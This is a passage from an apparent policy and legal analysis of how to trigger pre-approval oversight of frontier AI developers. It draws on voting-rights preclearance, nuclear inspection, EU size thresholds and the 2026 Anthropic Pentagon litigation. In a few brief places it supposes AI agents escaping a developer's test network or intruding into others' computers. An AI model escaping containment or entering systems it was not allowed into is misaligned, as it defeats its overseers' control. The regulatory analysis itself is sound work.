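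New York's legislature was less careful after a leak shut down Consolidated Edison's Indian Point 2 nuclear reactor in February 2000. It passed a law barring the company from charging customers for the replacement power, and in the text it accused the company of failing to take reasonable care. In *Consolidated Edison v. Pataki* (2002) the Second Circuit struck the law down as a bill of attainder, because the legislature had in effect found the company guilty and set the penalty.

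In *Kaspersky Lab v. DHS* (2018), the D.C. Circuit upheld Congress's ban on using a Russian antivirus company's products on federal computers. Congress feared that the Russian government could exploit the software, and the court considered removing it a reasonable precaution whether or not Kaspersky had done anything wrong.

A law that named OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and required approval for its riskier tests would therefore have a fair chance of being upheld, but it would probably fail if it also took away a year's profits. Legislators can avoid most of the danger with a general rule that could apply to any developer, such as one triggered by two intrusions in 24 months. They should not choose the look-back window so that only one company's past fits. Giving the company a way to end the restrictions also helps. In *Selective Service System v. Minnesota Public Interest Research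 Group* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld a law denying student aid to men who had not registered for the draft, stressing that they could still register and get the aid.

### What kind of hearing a developer is owed

A company facing a serious burden because of its conduct is normally entitled to notice and a chance to respond. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the likely value of better procedures, and the government's interest in acting quickly.

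The wording of a trigger affects how much a developer can dispute in court. In *Connecticut Department of Public Safety v. Doe* (2003), a man on the state's public sex offender register demanded a hearing on whether he was still dangerous. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the state owed him none, because the law listed everyone with a relevant conviction, dangerous or not. By the same reasoning, if a statute covers any developer whose systems have twice entered someone else's computers, the developer can contest whether that happened and whether the systems were its own. If the statute covers "careless" developers, each case could become a trial about carelessness. Counting incidents is a cruder test, but an agency can apply it in weeks.

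If Congress enacted a record trigger in 2027 and wanted it to count incidents from 2026, it would have to say so clearly, because courts presume that a statute attaches no new consequences to past conduct (*Landgraf v. USI Film Products*, 1994). With a clear statement, the law would probably stand, because the ban on ex post facto laws applies only to punishment. In *Smith v. Doe* (2003), the Supreme Court let Alaska register offenders whose crimes came before its registration law. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 similarly covered states because of what they had done in 1964.

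Economic laws that reach far into the past are riskier. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), a divided Court held that Congress could not use a 1992 law to bill a company for the health care of retired miners it had last employed in the 1960s. A window of two or three years is much shorter.

### Retaliation and the Anthropic cases

An official who can restrict a company for its conduct can also use that power against a critic. In 2026, two federal courts disagreed about whether this had happened to Anthropic.

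The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that prohibited using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It wanted a new contract allowing "all lawful uses." On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk." He formally did so on March 3 under two statutes, each with its own route to court.

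The designation is the closest recent test of a discretionary track-record trigger, though none of this was preclearance. It restricted one company because officials judged from its behavior that they couldn't trust it.

On August 27, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the designation under the other statute, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

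| Question | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Why did officials act? | Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive, and the government failed to show that it would have acted anyway | Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential |
| Did Anthropic fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
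| Was the procedure fair? | No, because officials gave it no chance to respond first and had no urgent reason for that | Yes, because it got prompt notice and then a fair chance to contest the decision |

Both courts relied on the same timeline. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit, observed that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding without suffering for it, and had won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Officials acted only when Anthropic rejected their terms. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion, in which Katsas gave little weight to Hegseth's remarks about the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric."

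Judge Rita Lin, in California, first noted that the usage limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic a security clearance. Nobody in the record had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The memorandum justifying the designation also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which made little sense if he believed the company might commit sabotage.

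The refusal mattered, since there would have been no break without it, and the memorandum strongly suggests that the publicity mattered too. When a decision has two motives, much depends on which side has the burden of proof. Lin required the government to show that it would have done the same without the criticism, while Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech was the cause.

The judges in Washington also split over what counts as a supply chain risk. The 2018 statute refers to the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority decided that a supplier needs no bad motive, so an openly stated limit on use could qualify. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deceptive, hostile acts. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology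 trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that ordinary license terms could now make a contractor a security risk.

Huamani's (2026) *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the Pentagon can, for now, keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it on defense work. In April, during the war with Iran, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the supply chain risk designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, includes that order.

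On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear it. He notes that the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

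A statute that counted defined events would have avoided much of this argument. Refusing a contract or publishing an essay is not a computer intrusion, and an official who tried to count it as one would quickly lose in court. Officials would still have discretion in borderline cases, such as whether a trivial incident qualifies. They would have the most discretion under a scheme run on national security grounds, where judges defer to them most.

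### Is releasing a model speech?

Capacity triggers are less open to claims of retaliation because they apply to every developer who builds above the threshold. Developers are more likely to challenge the requirements that follow from the trigger. If publishing a model is a form of speech, a law that forbids release without approval is a prior restraint, which American courts distrust more than almost any other restriction on speech.

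The nearest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a weapon, so the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed an export license to publish his program online. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint because it gave officials no firm deadline and almost unlimited discretion. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules first, so the ruling is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted the same principle but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban addressed what the program did.

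Model weights are harder for developers to defend as speech than source code, because a programmer can learn an author's ideas by reading code, but nobody reads the weights, which can number a trillion. A developer could reply that it shapes a model's output much as an editor shapes a newspaper. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Higher courts have not settled the question.

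*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) allowed a state to review films before their release only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to stop a film, and carried the burden of proof there. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) requires only definite standards and access to a court for permits that don't depend on the content of speech. It is unclear which kind of review an AI license resembles, because officials would say they were checking whether a model can help with a cyberattack, while developers would say the officials were judging what a model may tell people. A legislature could meet most of either test with published standards, a short deadline and prompt court review, but the unpublished federal review of 2026 would meet neither test.

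### Rules that fall on a few speakers

Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used, and in 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 worth for each publication. Only 11 publishers, with 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers, then owed the tax, and one company paid about two-thirds of the total. The Supreme Court struck the tax down in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). It found no sign that the state meant to punish anybody, but held that the exemption was enough to make the tax unconstitutional, because a tax that falls on so few papers gives the state a way to threaten them.

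The laws on frontier AI also fall on a few companies, and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act cited this as a selling point. If courts treat developers as speakers, *Minneapolis Star* will be a serious problem. The government's best answer comes from *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), where the Court said that a rule may single out one medium if "some special characteristic" of it justifies the difference. In that case, the characteristic was cable operators' control of the wire into the home. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court unanimously upheld a law that named TikTok and forced its Chinese owner to sell it or stop operating it in the United States. The Court cited the app's scale and the data that China could obtain through it.

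A compute threshold fits this reasoning fairly well, since the size of the training run is a reason to expect dangerous abilities. A revenue threshold fits less well because legislators add it mainly to spare small firms, and Minnesota's wish to spare small newspapers was not enough to justify its tax. Defenders of a revenue threshold would have to argue that large companies spread a dangerous model further. That is plausible for released models, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should apply to risks inside a company.

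No court appears to have ruled on a challenge to any of the three state frontier laws, in California, New York and Illinois. The laws impose light duties, so companies have little reason to sue. California's November suit against OpenAI won't test SB 53, because the state relied on older statutes. The federal government could still bring a challenge, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

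A company would most likely sue over forced disclosure. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because this forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. In December 2025, xAI sued the state over another law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. SB 53 requires more neutral disclosures, such as what a company tested for and what it found. But it also makes large developers describe how they judge catastrophic risk, and a developer could argue that this is an opinion the state has no right to demand.

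### Who may change the number

If Congress writes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations into a statute, an agency cannot change it. The Clean Air Act requires a permit to build a plant that will emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year. Plants emit greenhouse gases in far larger quantities than the pollutants Congress had in mind, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated that applying those thresholds to them would raise permit applications from about 800 a year to nearly 82,000. It therefore set the threshold for greenhouse gases at 100,000 tons. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the agency had no power to rewrite a clear number, even an unworkable one.

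A change in how an agency counts can fail in the same way. Investment advisers with fewer than 15 clients used to be exempt from registering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Hedge fund managers counted each fund as one client, so in 2004 the SEC began counting the investors inside the funds. The D.C. Circuit threw the rule out in *Goldstein v. SEC* (2006). An agency would risk the same result if, without authority from Congress, it began counting run-time compute under a law about training compute.

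Congress can avoid the problem by explicitly giving the agency the power. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but they still respect choices that Congress has expressly left to the agency. Congress must also give the agency some guidance. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court let the FCC set the charge that phone companies pay into a subsidy fund because the law stated the purpose and the limits. The July FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds. Letting the department lower them would be more controversial, but lawful if the bill listed what it had to consider, such as the abilities of models just below the threshold.

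### Europe's experience with size thresholds

Companies that have challenged a threshold in European courts have mostly lost so far. The Digital Markets Act presumes that certain platforms are "gatekeepers," which have extra duties toward their competitors and business users. The presumption applies if a platform has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and its owner has either €7.5 billion in annual EU revenue or a market value of €75 billion. A company can present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is an exception.

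ByteDance made such arguments for TikTok, saying that the company's value came mostly from its business in China and that TikTok was a challenger to Meta rather than an entrenched power. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in *ByteDance v Commission* (2024). It reasoned that ByteDance's high global value showed it had the money to compete, and that TikTok had quickly grown to about half the size of Facebook in Europe. The Commission has applied the exception to other services, however, accepting that Gmail and Apple's iMessage were not gatekeeper services even though they passed the numerical tests.

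*Zalando v Commission* (2025) was a dispute over how to count a platform's users. The Digital Services Act puts the strictest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers, and only the outside sales make it a platform. It had more than 83 million users but estimated from its sales figures that only about 31 million counted toward the threshold. The General Court held that the Commission could count all 83 million because Zalando could not show which users had seen the outside sellers' offers. The court also rejected the claim that the threshold was arbitrary, because a marketplace of that size can expose much of the population to illegal products.

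The ruling matters for compute too, because a developer that keeps poor records of its training may find that a regulator can count everything.

The Commission has lost in court for using the wrong legal form. In September 2025 the General Court annulled the supervisory fees the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because it had set its method of counting users through individual decisions instead of the delegated act the law required. A delegated act is a formal rule that the European Parliament and the member states can veto. The AI Act also requires a delegated act for any change to its compute threshold.

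To rebut the AI Act's presumption, a developer needs "sufficiently substantiated arguments", a phrase borrowed from the Digital Markets Act, that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. The law defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the best argument is evidence that the model lags well behind them. If the Commission has designated a model, its developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and it needs new reasons. The developer can also sue in the General Court, where ByteDance's defeat suggests that test results will help more than objections to the threshold.

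## How each trigger goes out of date

The voting formula's newest data were four decades old when the Supreme Court struck it down. An AI trigger can become just as outdated in a few years. President Biden's executive order introduced the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, when no developer was known to have trained a model with that much compute. Since then, developers have needed less compute to reach any given ability, and more of them have been able to afford training runs of that size. As a result, a fixed threshold misses more of the models that have the abilities it was meant to catch, while more models exceed it.

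### Less compute for the same ability

Developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation, such as cleaner training text and better network designs. Researchers measure this algorithmic progress by how fast the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. If it falls threefold a year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take 10²⁶ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, three years later. That is below both the European and American thresholds. At the illustrative rental price used earlier, the training run would cost about $3 million instead of $80 million.

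A threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to match a given ability is a cautious estimate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times, from a 2024 study, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives several times a year, possibly ten or more. The table shows how much compute it would take to match an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations.

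| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

The highest rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of a series of scores on a general test of ability, it picked out the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them. It then fitted a line through each group and averaged the slopes, with weights chosen by judgment, and found that the required compute halved about every two months. That rate can't last three years, since the bottom right figure is several hundred times less than the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

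MIRI's method measures how quickly followers catch up to a level someone else has already reached. Followers have advantages because they can copy published methods and train on the output of stronger models. They can also tune a small model to do well on a popular test without making it equally good at anything else, which would inflate the rate. But followers are the concern for a regulator worried about models below the threshold, so a catch-up rate is the right kind of number even if 60 is too high.

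Another approach is to hold compute constant and measure how much more capable models become. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) did this on a common scale of ability and found gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. The largest estimate is sixteen times the smallest, so no single rate is very reliable.

Small developers may benefit less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many improvements help mainly in large training runs. Its extrapolations suggest that two such changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. If that is right, a developer with a small budget does not get the full gain just by waiting.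 The study covers only the first stage of training, though, and developers have since made large gains in the reinforcement learning that follows it.

*The Closing Window* warns that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A good card that sustains 5 × 10¹³ operations a second performs about 1.6 × 10²¹ in a year. A training requirement of 10²⁶ operations would fall to that level in about ten years if it kept shrinking threefold a year, or in about five if it kept shrinking tenfold. The card could then train the model in a year, provided the model fitted in its memory.

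### More models above the threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast of how many models will cross the fixed thresholds. Kumar and Manning first projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that developers would spend 40 percent of it on training models for release, falling to 30 percent from 2027. They divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took roughly 90 percent of training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions.

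| By the end of | Models above 10²⁵: median (90% interval) | Models above 10²⁶: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

In April 2025, Epoch AI counted about 30 models above 10²⁵ and 2 above 10²⁶. The forecast started from 23 and 0 at the end of 2024, and steady growth from there to its medians for the end of 2025 would have given about 29 and 2 by mid-April. The match is good, but it is a weak test because the forecast was published that same month. The method also reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023, but its intervals were so wide that the counts were unlikely to fall outside them.

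A law could cover fewer or more models than these totals. Some of the models will be available only in China, and others will generate images or video, which Europe's rules may not cover. But Kumar and Manning did not count models that a second company modifies, and their data leave out many less prominent models.

The totals also count models, but the FRONTIER Act puts its duties mainly on companies, and one company may release several models a year. Kumar and Manning still expect more companies to train models at the largest scale. At most two developers can work at that scale if the largest training run uses half of a year's training compute, but up to twenty can if it uses a twentieth.

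Going by the medians, about 17 models would cross 10²⁶ operations in 2026 and about 34 in 2028, so a preclearance office that reviewed every one would need enough staff to double its output in two years. This growth doesn't mean that the threshold has become too low. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2028 should be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023, and the existence of 80 others doesn't make it safer. The case for raising the threshold depends on evidence that models just above it are harmless, which reviewers could gather from their own decisions.

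### Three ways to move a threshold

A legislature could define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator would reset the threshold every three months to cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest existing one. Their median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year would qualify from 2025 to 2028, with 90 percent intervals running from 6 to 35. A stable workload like that would make hiring reviewers much easier.

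But the threshold would rise with the largest run, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would start at 5 × 10²⁵ and reach 1.25 × 10²⁷ two years later. If the compute needed to match a given model fell threefold each year, matching a model at the original threshold would then take only about 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer could therefore train a model as capable as those the regulator used to review with less than 1/200 of the compute that triggers review.

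A relative threshold, which rises as the frontier advances, suits hacking much better than biological weapons. Software companies can use the newest models to find and fix the flaws that last year's models could exploit, so an old hacking ability may become less threatening over time. Help with making a biological weapon doesn't become less threatening in the same way, because people don't become immune to a pathogen when a better model comes out. A relative threshold can also stop covering a developer just because a competitor trained a bigger model.

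Merger law instead uses a formula to update its filing threshold. By the time Congress raised the threshold in 2001, inflation had been bringing smaller deals under review for more than two decades. Congress therefore also required the Federal Trade Commission to adjust it every year from 2005 in line with gross national product. By 2025 the threshold had risen from $50 million to $126.4 million. The adjustment causes little argument because government statisticians publish the index, merging companies can't influence it, and it rarely moves by more than a few percent.

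Compute has no such index. If Congress told an agency to lower the threshold each year by the measured rate of algorithmic progress, after two years it would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ under the lowest estimate in *The Closing Window* and 2.8 × 10²² under the highest, which a developer could reach for about $22,000. Companies facing new duties would bring experts to court to argue for a slower rate. Congress could avoid that dispute by setting an arbitrary schedule, such as halving the threshold every year unless the agency finds a reason not to, though the schedule would be wrong in some years.

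Lowering the threshold would also add to the workload, so no single number corrects both drifts. By Kumar and Manning's medians, a threshold of 10²⁵ covers about three times as many models at the end of 2026 as one of 10²⁶.

The third repair is to let an agency change the threshold. The European Commission can move its threshold in either direction. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, from the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security only "increase" its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising or keeping them. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule, so two and a half years could pass between one review and an increase resulting from the next. At the current pace, the largest training runs would grow more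 than fiftyfold in that time.

The restriction is hard to reconcile with the bill's criteria. The official must set each threshold at the level that best separates models posing catastrophic risk from the rest, taking into account advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency." Those advances are mostly reasons to lower a compute threshold. An official who concluded that models trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations had become dangerous could publish that finding but would have to leave the threshold at 10²⁶.

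Letting an agency raise thresholds but not lower them makes sense for the bill's dollar amounts, since inflation brings smaller companies over a fixed sum. It also reassures startups that the agency can't extend the law to them, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the rulemaking power as "narrow." For compute, replacing "increase" with "adjust" would fix the problem by letting the agency lower the threshold too. Trahan has since revised the bill, and the wording of that clause matters more to the bill's long-term reach than the starting number does.

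The Hawley-Blumenthal bill allows changes in both directions but makes them harder. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of a covered system, but, as Biometric Update explains, it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The old threshold would therefore remain whenever the two chambers were too busy or divided to pass one. Congress could instead let a new definition take effect unless both chambers rejected it within, say, 60 days. Elected officials would still have the final say, but their inaction would no longer keep an outdated threshold in place.

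A threshold also goes out of date between a law's passage and the date it takes effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of five before the duties began. A bill with such a delay should have the agency set the first threshold shortly before the duties start.

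### Why Congress kept the old voting data

When Congress renewed preclearance in 2006, the figures in the coverage formula were between 34 and 42 years old. The renewal was meant to last 25 years, so by its end the federal government would have been supervising counties partly on the basis of an election held 67 years earlier. Rep. Charlie Norwood of Georgia proposed using turnout in the three most recent presidential elections instead, but the House rejected the amendment 318 to 96.

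The members who voted no had a reasonable objection, because putting new numbers into the old formula would have produced a poor list. Its two criteria, voting tests and low turnout, no longer identified the places Congress had in mind in 1965. Congress had banned voting tests nationwide in the 1970s, so that criterion could not distinguish one place from another. Low turnout alone pointed to places such as Hawaii, which regularly has some of the lowest turnout in the country but no history like Mississippi's.

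Congress therefore needed a new measure, but any new measure would have produced a new list of states, and members from states joining the list would have had a reason to oppose the renewal. Keeping the old formula preserved a coalition that passed the bill 390 to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. The old formula may also have looked safer legally, because the Supreme Court had upheld it in 1966 and accepted a later extension of preclearance in 1980, but the Court struck the formula down in *Shelby County*.

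### The record that supervision erases

Basing a new formula on recent misconduct would also have been hard, because the better the review works, the cleaner a covered county's record becomes. When a county proposes a discriminatory rule, an objection blocks it, so no voter has reason to sue. Officials who expect an objection may never propose the rule.

Suppose two counties have equally hostile officials, who would each adopt three discriminatory rules in a decade if left alone. One county is under preclearance. Its officials drop two of the rules because they expect them to be rejected, and the Justice Department blocks the third. The other county adopts all three and loses three lawsuits. A formula that counts lost lawsuits would score the first county zero and the second three, releasing the county where supervision was working and covering the other. After another ten years, their scores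 might be reversed.

Counting objections as violations corrects part of this by giving the first county a score of one, but it still misses the two ideas that officials dropped without telling anyone. Objections also stop when coverage ends. The Justice Department has had almost no changes to object to since 2013, so the record of formerly covered places must now come mainly from lawsuits, which take years to finish.

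Capacity triggers don't lapse when a developer behaves well. A developer that has behaved perfectly under supervision for two years has still trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, so the trigger still covers it.

### A voting formula that moves with time

The main proposal to replace the old formula is the John R. Lewis Voting Rights Advancement Act, named after the civil rights leader and congressman. The House passed a version in 2021 by 219 votes to 212, but it failed in the Senate, and the 2025 version has not become law. Instead of fixed election years, its formula uses a count of violations over the previous 25 calendar years. It would cover:

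- a whole state with 15 or more violations anywhere inside it
- a whole state with 10 or more, if the state government itself committed at least one
- a single county or other local jurisdiction with 3 or more

Violations include final court rulings that a jurisdiction discriminated in voting, refusals of preclearance by the court in Washington, and objections by the Attorney General. Settlements count if they made a jurisdiction change or abandon a challenged rule, so a state can't avoid a violation by settling and dropping the rule. The Attorney General would recount violations early each year and publish the result, and coverage would last ten years from the start of the year in which a jurisdiction qualified.

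Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina, Texas and Virginia would probably stay on the list. Alaska and Arizona would probably leave, and California, Florida, New York and North Carolina, where the old formula covered only certain counties, would be covered in full. These changes answer the complaint that Congress had frozen the map in the 1960s.

The ten-year term also slows the self-erasing effect. Suppose a state has 15 violations spread evenly over the past 25 years and commits no more once coverage begins. Its count soon falls to 14 as the oldest violation drops out of the window. Without the minimum term, the state could leave after a year or two, before anyone had learned whether it had changed. With the term, it stays covered for ten years. A state that starts with 30 violations would not fall below 15 for about 12 years, and the ten-year term would keep it covered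 for about 22, so supervision lasts longer for states with worse records.

But the evidence behind the formula is running out. Objections made before *Shelby County* will start to leave the window in large numbers during the next decade, and all of them will be gone by 2039. The Supreme Court's narrowing of Section 2 will probably lead to fewer new court findings.

### How long an AI incident stays informative

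Copying the 25-year window for AI would make no sense. AI needs a shorter one, long enough to tell careless companies from unlucky ones but short enough that the incidents still reflect how a company operates now.

Suppose that serious incidents happen at random, on average once every four years for a careful developer and once a year for a careless one. A rule covers any developer with at least two incidents in the window. The table gives the chance that each developer is covered at a given moment.

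| Look-back window | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 26% |
| 2 years | 9% | 59% |
| 4 years | 26% | 91% |
| 10 years | 71% | Nearly 100% |
| 25 years | 99% | Nearly 100% |

A one-year window misses the careless developer most of the time. A ten-year window catches it but usually covers the careful developer too, because even a careful developer often has two accidents in a decade. The gap between their chances of being covered is widest at about four years, assuming neither company changes. A longer window would need a higher count, which is why the voting bill requires 15 violations rather than two.

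But AI developers can change within months. A company may rebuild its test network after an escape and lose the team that designed the old one. If an incident loses half its value as evidence every year, it counts for a quarter after two years and a sixteenth after four. The older half of a four-year window would then add little, which supports the 24-month window in the earlier example. The halving rate is an assumption, because nobody has enough AI incidents to measure it, and the mining studies that linked lesser incidents to deaths looked only one year ahead.

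How quickly an incident goes out of date probably depends on what went wrong. If agents escaped because of a badly configured network, the incident is little evidence about the company once engineers have replaced that network and outsiders have checked the new one. If they escaped because managers overruled the security team to meet a release date, the incident remains informative for as long as those managers are in charge. A legislature could count technical failures for two years and false statements to regulators for five, because false statements reflect how a company deals with its overseers more than which model it was running.

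Supervision would also make an AI developer's track record hard to interpret. After two years of approved tests and no escapes, a regulator couldn't tell whether the company had become more careful or whether reviewers had caught its mistakes. The company's applications are better evidence. A company that has improved should submit plans that reviewers can approve unchanged, while one that depends on reviewers will keep having plans sent back for the same flaws. Bailout used a similar test, requiring a county to go ten years without an objection. For AI, one year without a plan sent back for a serious flaw might be enough, because developers would have to file so often.

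Even good applications are written by a company that knows somebody will read them, so a regulator can learn more by ending supervision in stages. The developer could first run tests of less capable models without approval, but would still have to report them. Some mines improved after an MSHA warning and then slipped back, which is a reason for this caution.

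## Designs that use both triggers

A capability trigger treats careful and careless companies alike, and a track-record trigger applies only after a developer has failed. American reactor inspection, New York's voting law and a voting bill in Congress each combine the two triggers differently, and an AI law could borrow from all of them.

### Inspect everyone, and poor performers more closely

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects every commercial power reactor in the United States, however well its owner runs it. A reactor's results determine how much extra attention it gets. Inspectors grade each problem by its importance to safety, from Green (very low) through White (low) and Yellow (moderate) to Red (high). Owners also submit nearly two dozen performance indicators, according to Lochbaum's *Reactor Performance* (2024). Together, the grades and indicators place the reactor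 in one of five columns, which the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out.

| Column | What puts a reactor there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing worse than Green, apart from White problems the plant found itself | Normal inspections |
| 2 | Any other White result | The plant analyzes the cause, and inspectors check its analysis |
| 3 | One Yellow result | Inspectors also judge for themselves how far the problem extends, and a regional official meets senior managers |
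| 4 | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | A much broader inspection, an outside assessment of the plant's safety culture, written commitments, and possibly a shutdown order |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the owner can or will protect the public | A shutdown order |

After a shutdown over poor performance, the owner may need the NRC's approval to restart. Only at that point does the system become preclearance.

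The Palo Verde plant in Arizona shows how the steps work. When its results began to slip, its owner blamed isolated occurrences and statistical anomalies, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011). The extra inspections that came with Column 2 found several more "isolated occurrences," which was better evidence about whether the first signs had been bad luck. The plant fell to Column 4, and the owner replaced its senior managers.

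The NRC's rules also settle several problems that a record trigger for AI would face. A graded finding counts while the owner appeals it, so a plant can't avoid extra oversight by litigating, as mine operators once did. If one failure shows up in both an inspection and an indicator, the NRC normally counts it once. A finding stays on the record until inspectors accept the repair. A plant in Column 4 must also carry out its written commitments, and the NRC can continue some of the extra oversight for up to two years after the plant leaves that column.

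Officials can depart from the prescribed response, and by the NRC's count they have done so 23 times since 2000. In 2015, for example, they put the Monticello plant in Minnesota in Column 2 instead of Column 4. Under the current manual, a departure can change how the agency responds but should not change a plant's column, and the agency must publish its reasons.

The system depends on normal inspections finding small problems before large ones develop. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which the NRC had rated a good performer, found that acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid.

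The July FRONTIER Act has tiers too, but a developer moves to a higher tier by earning and spending more, regardless of its conduct. An AI law modeled on the NRC's system would also move a developer up when inspectors found serious problems.

### Either trigger is enough

New York became one of the first states to revive preclearance when Gov. Kathy Hochul signed its own John R. Lewis Voting Rights Act in 2022, as Fox 5 NY's *NY enacts landmark voting rights law* reported. Under the law's text, in the New York State Senate's *Preclearance* (2024), a local government needs approval for most kinds of voting change if it meets any one of these tests:

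- In the past 25 years, a court order or government enforcement action has rested on a finding that it violated voting rights.
- In the past 25 years, at least three orders or enforcement actions have rested on findings that it violated civil rights laws against discrimination.
- It is a county where, at some point in the past ten years, a minority group's arrest rate exceeded the group's share of voting-age citizens by at least 20 percentage points. The group must have at least 10,000 voting-age citizens or make up 10 percent of them.
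- At some point in the past ten years, its dissimilarity index, a measure of segregation, exceeded 50 for a minority group compared with non-Hispanic white residents. The group must have at least 25,000 voting-age citizens or make up 10 percent of them.

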